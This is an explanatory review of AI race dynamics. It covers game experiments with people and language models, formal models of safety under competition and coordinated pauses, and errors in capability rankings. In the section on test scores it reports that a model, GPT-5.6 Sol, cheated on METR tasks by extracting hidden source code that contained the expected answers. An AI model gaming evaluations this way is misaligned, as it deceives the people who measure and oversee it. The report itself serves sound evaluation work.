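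The rules of the game make it hard to isolate how being ahead or behind affects players' choices. A player can be one step ahead only by having chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival, so the leaders include many people inclined to choose Unsafe anyway. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This mix of players could hide a tendency for people to become more careful when they are ahead. Researchers could test for that tendency by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

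If people who fall behind do choose Unsafe more often, the reason may be fear of losing. Or they may have noticed that a setback affects only winners, so the less likely they are to win, the less they risk by choosing Unsafe. An experiment in which the loser could also suffer a setback would distinguish between these explanations.

Together, the factors in the analysis leave most of the variation in players' choices unexplained. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it again later, but this result is only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis.

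### The prize was the same for everyone

In all three groups, the winner received 100 units and the loser none, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would behave more safely if the prize were shared. It also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

Sharing the prize could make always choosing Safe better than always choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the loser receives 25 of the 100 units. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, always choosing Safe would then earn 30.4 units, instead of the 5.4 it earns when the loser gets nothing, while always choosing Unsafe would still earn 27.2. But players in the experiment barely responded when the researchers raised the maximum risk from 60% to 90%, which changed the payoffs even more, so they might not respond to a shared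 prize either.

The experiment also left out accidents that hurt other people, since a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk. Players might have been more careful if a setback could also have hurt someone else, or less careful if it had hurt only others. The £2 prize is tiny compared with the revenue at stake for a developer, and such decisions at a company involve managers, engineers and lawyers who can object. The finding most likely to carry over to developers is that people respond to a rival's visible choices, since they also watch what their competitors release.

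### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. They accessed the models through APIs, and each model played against a copy of itself.

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore used 685 test answers to check how well one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model almost always recalled the rules and single-round payoffs correctly, but it struggled to keep track of the race.

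| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model and was not one of the seven in the main comparison. The larger models may keep track of the race much better, but this audit can't confirm that.

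The wording of the game also affected choices. In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and presented the same rules through different stories. The story changed how often the model chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices are weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety.

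Pham and colleagues published results at each risk level for five of the seven models. The table compares those five with the human players, ordered from most to least frequent choice of Unsafe.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
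| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Google models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. GPT-5.4-nano played differently from people, although its figures in the table are the closest to theirs. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move had 48% of the influence on the prediction for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose choices were almost unpredictable.

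The average for Claude Opus 5 is even more misleading. The model chose Unsafe 33% of the time in the first five rounds, but it did so almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The overall average implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. These choices earn the most for a player who expects the rival to choose the same way, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones only at 10%. The rival here was a copy of the same model, which is much more predictable than another company would be.

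People also varied more than language models did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 players into eleven common patterns of play based on their first five rounds. They found people in all eleven patterns, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. A language model that matched the human average therefore wouldn't reproduce the unusually cautious or reckless people, who matter most in a race where one reckless contestant can endanger everyone.

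Instructions had a larger effect than anything else Pham and colleagues varied in these races. They told some models how willing the executive running the company was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let a language model make such decisions, the risks the company took could depend mostly on how someone had written the model's instructions.

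Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results can't resolve the theoretical disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

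Position had no consistent effect in these larger races. When no executive was described, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when in front or tied and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think the pattern reversed because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, a problem that also affects the human results.

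### Experiments that change the rewards or show the scores

In an experiment with 400 students, Brookins and colleagues varied how competitive the rewards were and what the students knew about their rivals. The students had to choose between careful and fast work, much as a developer does when it decides how long to test a model.

Each student saw 15 face-down cards, each red or green, and turned over between 5 and 15 of them before guessing which colour was in the majority. Students could turn over 100 cards in each block of the game, so checking more cards for each guess meant making fewer guesses. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess. A student who guessed the majority colour among the cards turned over would be right 71% of the time with five cards and 79% of the time with ten. Two guesses with five cards each would earn 0.83 points on average, compared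 with 0.59 points for one guess with ten.

Some students earned $1.50 per point regardless of rank. Others competed in groups of five, where the top student earned $2.50 per point, the bottom one $0.50, and the other three $1.50. After each block, students saw how many cards the rest of their group had turned over, the others' scores, both, or neither. The table shows the estimated effect of competitive rewards in the first block after students received this information. More guesses mean less checking, and students made about 13 guesses on average.

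| What students saw about the others | Effect of competitive rewards on the number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.14 |
| Amount of checking | +0.80 |
| Scores | +1.15 |
| Both | +1.02 |

Competition made students slightly more careful when they knew nothing about each other, although this result is only marginally significant. When they could see how the others were doing, competition made them less careful. The effect is modest, since going from 13 guesses to 14 reduces the cards checked per guess from 7.7 to 7.1.

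Seeing the scores alone did not make competing students much less careful. Most of the difference in that row comes from students without competitive rewards, who checked more cards after seeing the others' scores. Competing students checked clearly fewer cards only when they saw both the others' scores and how much checking the others had done. A capability ranking is closer to the scores-only version, because it shows how well a model performs but not how long its developer spent testing it.

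Checking less was reasonable in this game, because turning over only five cards gave the highest average score, and a wrong guess lost one point and hurt nobody. The experiment shows that competition and visible results together can make people less careful, but it doesn't show that people would be careless enough to endanger others. The rewards were also far from winner-takes-all, since even the student in last place was paid for each point.

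People may gamble in a contest even when gambling can't help them win. Brookins and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Players took risks anyway, and took more when there were more competitors or when they had seen how much the previous winner earned. In the variance models, by contrast, a larger field leads contestants to gamble only because gambling improves their chances. If managers at AI companies react the same way as the players, news of a rival's success could encourage them to take risks that don't improve their own company's chances.

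In a 2014 experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy let people invest in a simple lottery and varied how often they received feedback. More frequent feedback made people take less risk when they were paid for their own results, but more risk when they competed. AI developers get frequent feedback on their position, since some rankings change every week.

A ranking may affect people even if no money depends on it. Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014) had people choose investments and told them how they ranked. Those who were behind preferred investments that usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot, while those who were ahead preferred investments that usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot. This happened whether or not their pay depended on rank, which suggests that they cared about rank for its own sake.

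The leaders preferred investments with steady gains and a rare large loss, so being ahead doesn't always mean playing it safe. These investments look cautious until the loss happens. Skipping a safety test is similar, since it saves a little time with each release and very occasionally leads to a disaster.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested finance professionals and, according to Brookins and colleagues, found the usual pattern, in which leaders protect their position while those behind take more risk. Professionals are a better guide to company managers than students are, because they are used to deciding about risk. But those in the study decided alone and about money, while a release decision involves many people and several kinds of harm.

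### How well the theory predicts people's gambles

The theory of gambling for rank predicts that a contestant's choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the rival can take the same gamble. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested this with pairs of people who each chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and most behaved roughly as predicted. People can evidently solve this problem when there are only two contestants and two options, and they know the odds. But an AI developer has to guess how likely an untried training method is to succeed, and may not know which methods its rivals are using.

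People follow the theory less closely when they can also choose how hard to work. Hvide's model predicts that contestants will take as much risk as possible and put in little effort. In a 2010 experiment by Nieken, which Brookins and colleagues summarise, people did work less when luck had more influence on the result, but they did not choose the highest level of risk. Vandegrift and Brown (2003) found that less able people were more likely to choose high-risk strategies, but only when the task was simple.

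People therefore took more risk than theory predicts in Eriksen and Kvaløy's contest and less than it predicts in Nieken's. The theory is better at predicting which contestants will gamble than how much. A calculated limit, such as the 36% accident risk that a laggard would accept in an earlier example, is not a forecast of what a real company would do.

### Fund managers, farmers and football teams

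Field studies involve people with far more at stake. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that mutual fund managers who were below the industry average halfway through the year made their portfolios riskier. Knoeber and Thurman (1994) found that less able chicken producers used methods with more variable results. Brookins and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that contestants who are behind take more risk. However, Taylor's work on mutual funds points to more risk-taking by the leaders.

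Contestants who are behind also tend to differ from the leaders in other ways. A weak fund manager might choose a risky portfolio out of poor judgment rather than to catch up. To separate the effect of being behind from the effect of these differences, researchers need a situation in which chance influences who is ahead. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, identified one in professional football, where two teams play each other twice and each has an advantage in one game. Which team has its advantage first is random, so it doesn't depend on how good the teams are. Chance plays no such role in which AI developer is ahead, and a developer that is behind may also have less money, weaker researchers or different views about safety.

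Fund managers resemble AI developers in that much of the loss from a failed gamble falls on other people. But a fund manager's losses fall on clients, who chose the fund and can withdraw their money. A manager can also reverse a risky bet quickly by selling shares, whereas a developer can't recover the months of computing power it has put into a training run.

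## Is a race safer when developers know who is ahead?

Seeing how rivals are doing can make competitors less careful, as it did in Brookins and colleagues' experiment. An accurate capability ranking shows each AI developer how good its rivals' released models are and how close the race is.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes a race safer. Their evidence consists of formal models, which nobody has tested on AI developers.

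### Why knowledge could add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capability increases the risk of disaster, a result they called surprising. In their model of a race, safety lowers a developer's score and the highest score wins. They compared three cases: developers know nobody's capability, not even their own; each developer knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's, as with an accurate public ranking.

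Suppose there are two developers whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, and the enmity between them is e. Their best choices of safety, up to a maximum of 1, are:

- **Unknown capabilities:** both choose μ/(2e).
- **Private knowledge:** a developer with capability c chooses c/(1 + e).
- **Public knowledge:** the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas imply in a winner-takes-all race (e = 1).

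| Range of capability (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A race is more dangerous when each developer knows only its own capability than when developers know no one's capability, including their own. A developer that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and it still wins if its rival is even weaker. Letting developers know each other's capabilities adds another danger, because two strong developers may discover that they are close in capability.

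But public knowledge can also make a leader more careful. The next table compares two pairs of developers when μ is 1.5 and e is 1.

| Capabilities of the two developers | Leader's safety, private knowledge | Leader's safety, public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A ranking intensifies competition when it shows that two developers are close, because the leader would otherwise have felt fairly secure. If the gap is wide, the leader learns that it can take full safety precautions without losing its lead, so competition relaxes.

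On balance, these effects can make publication safer even in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.6, the risk is 79% with private knowledge and 72% with public knowledge. Their conclusion that public knowledge increases the risk holds only when rivals are hostile enough and their capabilities vary enough.

### How decisive the race has to be

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states racing for a military technology, a disaster hurts both equally, and a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

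P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows, the race becomes more and more like Armstrong and colleagues'.

If two states are equally capable and know it, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(e·m), capped at 1. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two equal states |
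|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

At a decisiveness of 2, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, so it gains nothing overall. At a decisiveness of 10, giving up the same amount of safety raises its chance from 50% to almost 75%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. For the values they plot (an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44), publishing capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but a developer that tests its own models can hardly remain ignorant of their capabilities.

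When two states are nearly level, each cuts safety because a small advantage could change the winner. This temptation fades quickly as luck matters more in deciding the winner, so close rivals' caution increases the most. When each state knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether the race is close, so it is slower to become more careful. Luck also lets weak, careless states win more often.

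Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that physicists' estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when scientists in several countries still published their results. By 1942, the US government could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily and worked in secret. If AI developers become able to predict what more computing power will achieve, rankings could become dangerous even if they were harmless early in the race.

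Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical examples to illustrate the two effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, which believed it was far behind, quickly built its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented that build-up. In contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the space race by revealing that it was close, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it and both races had other causes.

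The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser contribute to the danger, as a second-placed AI developer could, safety fell. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. If both contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose at most 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless that level was already the maximum.

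Companies differ from states in ways that affect these results. A company can be second and still be profitable, which lowers e, and a government can punish it for an accident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager still apply the model to companies in a summary of their work posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about how research effort turns into success. Fear of lawsuits or concern about safety among the laboratories' researchers could explain it equally well, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying on any single model.

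### Seeing a rival stop

Developers may also want to know whether a rival is still developing its AI or has paused. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

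Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this problem with two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced the technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The danger ends only when both have stopped, after which each keeps earning from what it has built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops developing, both will stop once the risk is high enough. Suppose another month of development would raise the industry's profits by 1%, and would raise one firm's share of them from 50% to 51% if its rival stood still. That firm's profits would grow by about 3%, so it would be willing to continue until the chance of disaster reached 3% a month. At that point, it knows that its rival would see it stop and have no reason to go on alone. Stopping would therefore end the danger, so neither firm goes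 further.

This limit of 3% risk a month isn't necessarily safe, because the risk adds up to about 31% a year. If extra progress didn't affect market shares, the firms would stop at 1% a month. Immediate news about a rival prevents an endless race, but it doesn't remove the reward for being ahead.

When news is delayed, stopping first hurts a firm because its technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival learns that the firm has stopped. The table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, in which racing forever is worth 1.18 units to each firm and stopping together is worth 10.

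| Average time until a rival notices | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 |

If a rival takes longer than 15 units of time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm gains nothing by stopping alone, and both may race forever. If the rival notices sooner, at least one firm eventually stops and the other follows, but each would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by continuing and each waits for the other to give in. Once the delay is short, shortening it further reduces the advantage of stopping second over stopping first, from 2.20 units at an average delay of 1 to 0.07 at a delay of 0.01, so the firms have less reason to hold out.

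The danger in this example is extreme. If time is measured in years, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so stopping is attractive even when the rival takes years to notice. If the danger were smaller, the rival would have to notice sooner for stopping to be attractive.

### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be the type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. In this case, faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because a rival that is willing to stop will respond sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting, because it can carry on until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

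In the same numerical example, suppose that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The outcome depends on how long a stop takes to notice:

- **More than about 2.3 units of time:** Both firms can stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. They may also race forever.
- **Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units:** Both race forever. Waiting for proof is now cheap enough to ruin an agreed date, but news is still too slow for either firm to go first.
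- **Less than about 0.6 units:** Going first can pay, and two willing firms are less likely to race forever.

A moderate improvement in detection could therefore end an agreement that worked when news was slow. If each firm sees less than about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race forever, no matter how fast news travels. These percentages are low only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

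Clark (2026) discussed an earlier version of the paper in *Import AI 468* and concluded that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development, along with tools to verify it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that others would need to check.

### Scores describe the past

A capability ranking cannot provide the information that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need, because an agreement to stop depends on what rivals are doing now, and a ranking covers finished models, usually after their release. A developer that stopped training today could keep its rank for weeks, and one that was secretly training a much stronger model could look as if it had stopped. Even a new release may come from training that ended months ago.

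Suppose a developer that is still racing releases a model at random times, every three months on average, and a rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has stopped racing. If the rival relies on the ranking alone, it should raise that estimate to only 66% after two months without a release, and to 88% after six. The rival could find out sooner from other information.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this gap between internal and released models. Firms in the paper's model can slow down, pause and restart, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced released model is ahead of safety research, so the firms could avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety research.

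If models stay hidden until release, a firm can break such an agreement and build up a lead before its rival finds out. Its lead is

L × (1 − g)

where L is the delay before release and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firm's top speed. With a six-month delay and safety research at half the top speed, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress.

The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where it must be short for the agreement to hold. When the danger is lower, firms won't keep to the safe pace even if releases are prompt, and when it is higher, they can keep to it however long the delay is. Shortening the delay never makes cooperation harder in this model, but it can in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms cannot restart and may doubt that a rival will ever stop.

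Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, could fill this role. Fudenberg and Koh assume that unreleased models are harmless, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that they may not be, so embedded evaluators may be even more useful than the analysis implies.

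Publishing scores also differs from publishing research, which would remove the contest in Gan's model. A developer that is behind can learn from a ranking how far behind it is, but not how to catch up.

### When a warning looks like a tactic

A developer might try to slow its rivals by sharing evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

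Suspicion of a rival can make its safety warnings much less persuasive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory sees a 10% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. Its rival's warning system detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. A warning raises the laboratory's estimate to 50% if it trusts its rival, but only to 17% if it thinks the rival would issue a warning in half of all safe cases.

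The early-warning model predicts that developers may wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even strong evidence then fails to produce joint action. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can make this worse, because rivals learn to distrust disclosures. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. Two developers of similar capability may therefore find it easier to believe each other, although they also have more reason to race.

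Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a limited accident would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it led to new liability rules or changed the rewards in some other way. The accident could even speed up the race if each developer thought its own AI was safer than its rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier, because firms that hold back together keep profitable businesses. The effect of a believable warning may therefore depend on how much developers can keep if nobody wins.

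### Whether today's market meets the conditions

Publishing an accurate ranking is most likely to make developers more careful when it reveals wide gaps, or when a small lead has little effect on who wins. Today's gaps are narrow and the lead changes often, so developers mostly learn from a ranking that their rivals are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues' comparison of public and private knowledge averages over wide and narrow gaps, so it may make publication look safer than it is in today's close market.

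However, a published ranking may add little to what developers know, because they can test a rival's model themselves as soon as it is released. Users and investors depend more on published results, so a ranking may affect developers mainly by changing how much first place is worth.

Nobody has estimated the decisiveness of the AI race. The second-placed developer's large revenues suggest that a lead doesn't yet decide everything, but developers may expect that to change. Revenue figures can't be used to tell whether the market is above or below the crossover at a decisiveness of 6, because that number is in the model's own units.

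The conditions for stopping together are further from being met. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements may make each company more willing to believe the others would stop, but neither they nor a public ranking can show whether a rival has stopped training.

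## How does measurement error in rankings change the choice?

Developers can use a ranking to judge how close a race is only if the ranking is accurate, and the errors in current rankings are often larger than the gaps between the leading models. Tests and votes provide direct evidence of the size of these errors. We have to infer how the errors affect safety effort from theoretical models of contests, because the evidence about AI companies covers how they report scores, not how long they test their models.

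### Errors in test scores

Test conditions can affect a score more than the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model keep more of its earlier work. Astra's score under the Standard harness also varied with the reasoning setting, from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the most. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it never scored below 96.7%.

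According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra is also far ahead of Sol in a fair comparison. But Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the order of Astra and Opus 5 could depend on which harness each one uses. Harnesses don't always affect scores this much. When Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, the harness could greatly change the cost even when success rates were similar.

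Scoring rules can have an equally large effect. METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
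|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A rival with a 50-hour horizon would rank above Sol under the first rule and below it under the other two.

Small tests add random error. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that its scores for two other models on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed twice in about a day.

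| Version of the announcement | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First copy, 3 September | 87.8% | 83% |
| Later that day | 78% | 80.5% |
| 4 September | 83% | 83% |

Fable 5.1 was first ahead of Sol, then behind it, then level. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes, and that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points". All these scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so Fable's fall of nearly ten points would be four problems. If the 41 problems are a sample from a much larger set, and a model can solve 83% of that set, the choice of problems alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 6 points. With 1,000 problems, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

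Adding questions to a test doesn't help if the questions are faulty. Suppose a coding test rejects correct solutions to 10% of its tasks. A perfect model would score about 90%, and the ranking of models near that score would depend partly on which ones happened to pass the faulty checks.

### How votes become a rating

Arena's ratings have other errors because they come from users' votes. Arena's software fits the Bradley–Terry model to those votes by adjusting all the ratings together until each AI model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win. An upset therefore affects the ratings more than an expected result does. If an AI model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent and loses, it falls 0.95 of a win short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

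Arena originally used Elo ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model handles ties and missing comparisons better, provided its assumptions hold. One assumption is that a single number can describe how much users like a model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of users prefer six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% prefer them in the reverse order. Model f then ranks last, although it is the favourite of 40% of users. The same ranking could also result from tastes in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, and collecting more votes would not distinguish the two cases.

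More votes do reduce random error. For a model that faces opponents of about its own strength, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a 95% margin of error of roughly

681 / √n rating points

where n is the number of votes. In one copy of Arena's text ranking, the leading model had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes, with a margin of ±10, and the second had 1,522 points from 20,779 votes, with a margin of ±5. The formula gives 10.4 and 4.7. If the two errors are independent, there is about a one in four chance that the second model is really the better one.

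Each model would need about 58,000 votes before a 4-point lead exceeded the margin of error. New models start with few votes, so their rankings are the least certain, and these models often compete for first place.

### How few votes can change first place

When two models are nearly level, a few votes can decide which comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a different method on the same votes and found that removing five or reversing three would change which model came first.

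These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes that would change the rankings most. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Across seven datasets, it took an average of 13 times as many chosen changes to make one model overtake another by more than the margins of error.

Careful test design also makes rankings less sensitive to a few votes. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 specially written questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change which model ranked first, compared with 0.003% of votes on Arena.

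A model's rank can change even if nobody votes on it again. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, 28 others moved by up to ten positions. A developer could therefore appear to overtake a rival because Arena had dropped a third company's old model.

### What one more point is worth

Error can reduce the reward for cutting safety. Suppose two developers are equally good, and each one's published score is its true performance plus an independent error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2. One more point of true performance puts a developer first only if it would otherwise have finished less than a point behind. The chance of that is approximately

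1 / (2s√π) ≈ 0.28/s

The extra point raises the developer's chance of ranking first by 5.6 percentage points if the error is 5 points, but by only 2.8 percentage points if the error is 10 points.

Suppose first place is worth 100 units more than second. A developer can gain one point of performance by skipping a round of safety tests, but this raises its expected losses from accidents by 4 units. If the measurement error in the ranking is 5 points, the extra point of performance is worth 5.6 units, which is more than 4, so the developer skips the tests. If the error is 10 points, the extra point is worth only 2.8 units, so the developer does the tests. The choice changes at an error of about 7 points.

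*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) makes the same calculation for workers competing for promotion. In its model, people work until the cost of a little more effort equals the gap between the prizes multiplied by the added chance of winning. An employer can offset the effect of luck on effort by widening the gap. For AI developers, doubling the measurement error halves the reward for a shortcut unless the value of first place also doubles.

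Later work, including Nieken's experiment on luck and effort and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of less decisive races, mostly supports the basic effect. But noise weakens the reward for everything a developer does to raise its score, including honest research.

The calculation applies only to rewards that depend on the published ranking. Errors in the ranking don't affect customers who try both models and choose the better one, so they don't reduce the pressure to please those customers.

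How the error is distributed matters as well as its size. Suppose a score's error has a standard deviation of 1 point in 95% of tests and 20 points in the other 5%, which gives an overall standard deviation of about 4.6. Because most comparisons are still precise, one more point raises the chance of ranking first by about 24 percentage points. With a bell-curve error of the same overall standard deviation, it would raise the chance by about 6.

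Errors also partly cancel when models answer the same questions. Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Rank Confidence Sequences* that a question that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, 5-point errors affect the order only as much as independent 2.5-point errors would. One more point of performance is then worth about 11 percentage points, twice as much as before.

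### When noise adds to the pressure

If one developer is clearly ahead, measurement error can make extra performance more valuable. The table shows how much one more point of performance raises the chance of ranking first, in percentage points, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| True gap between the developers | Error of 2 points | Error of 5 points | Error of 10 points |
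|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 points | under 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The figures are the same for the leader and the laggard. A developer that is 10 points ahead in a precise ranking has almost nothing to gain from another point, so it can keep testing. In a noisy ranking, it could lose first place by chance, and an extra point makes that less likely. Noise therefore helps most when the race is close, as it is today, and can do harm when one developer is far ahead.

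Noise can also make a developer appear to have fallen behind when it hasn't. If a developer is really 3 points ahead and each score has an error of 5 points, it appears second 34% of the time. Over six rankings with independent errors, it has a 91% chance of appearing second at least once. A developer that shortened its tests whenever this happened would often do so while still ahead.

A careful developer would allow for the error. Suppose it expects the two models to be about level, with a standard deviation of 5 points for the true gap. If a ranking places it 4 points behind, it should estimate that it is 1.3 points behind, with a 37% chance that it is ahead. But it may still hurry if it expects customers and investors to treat the ranking as accurate.

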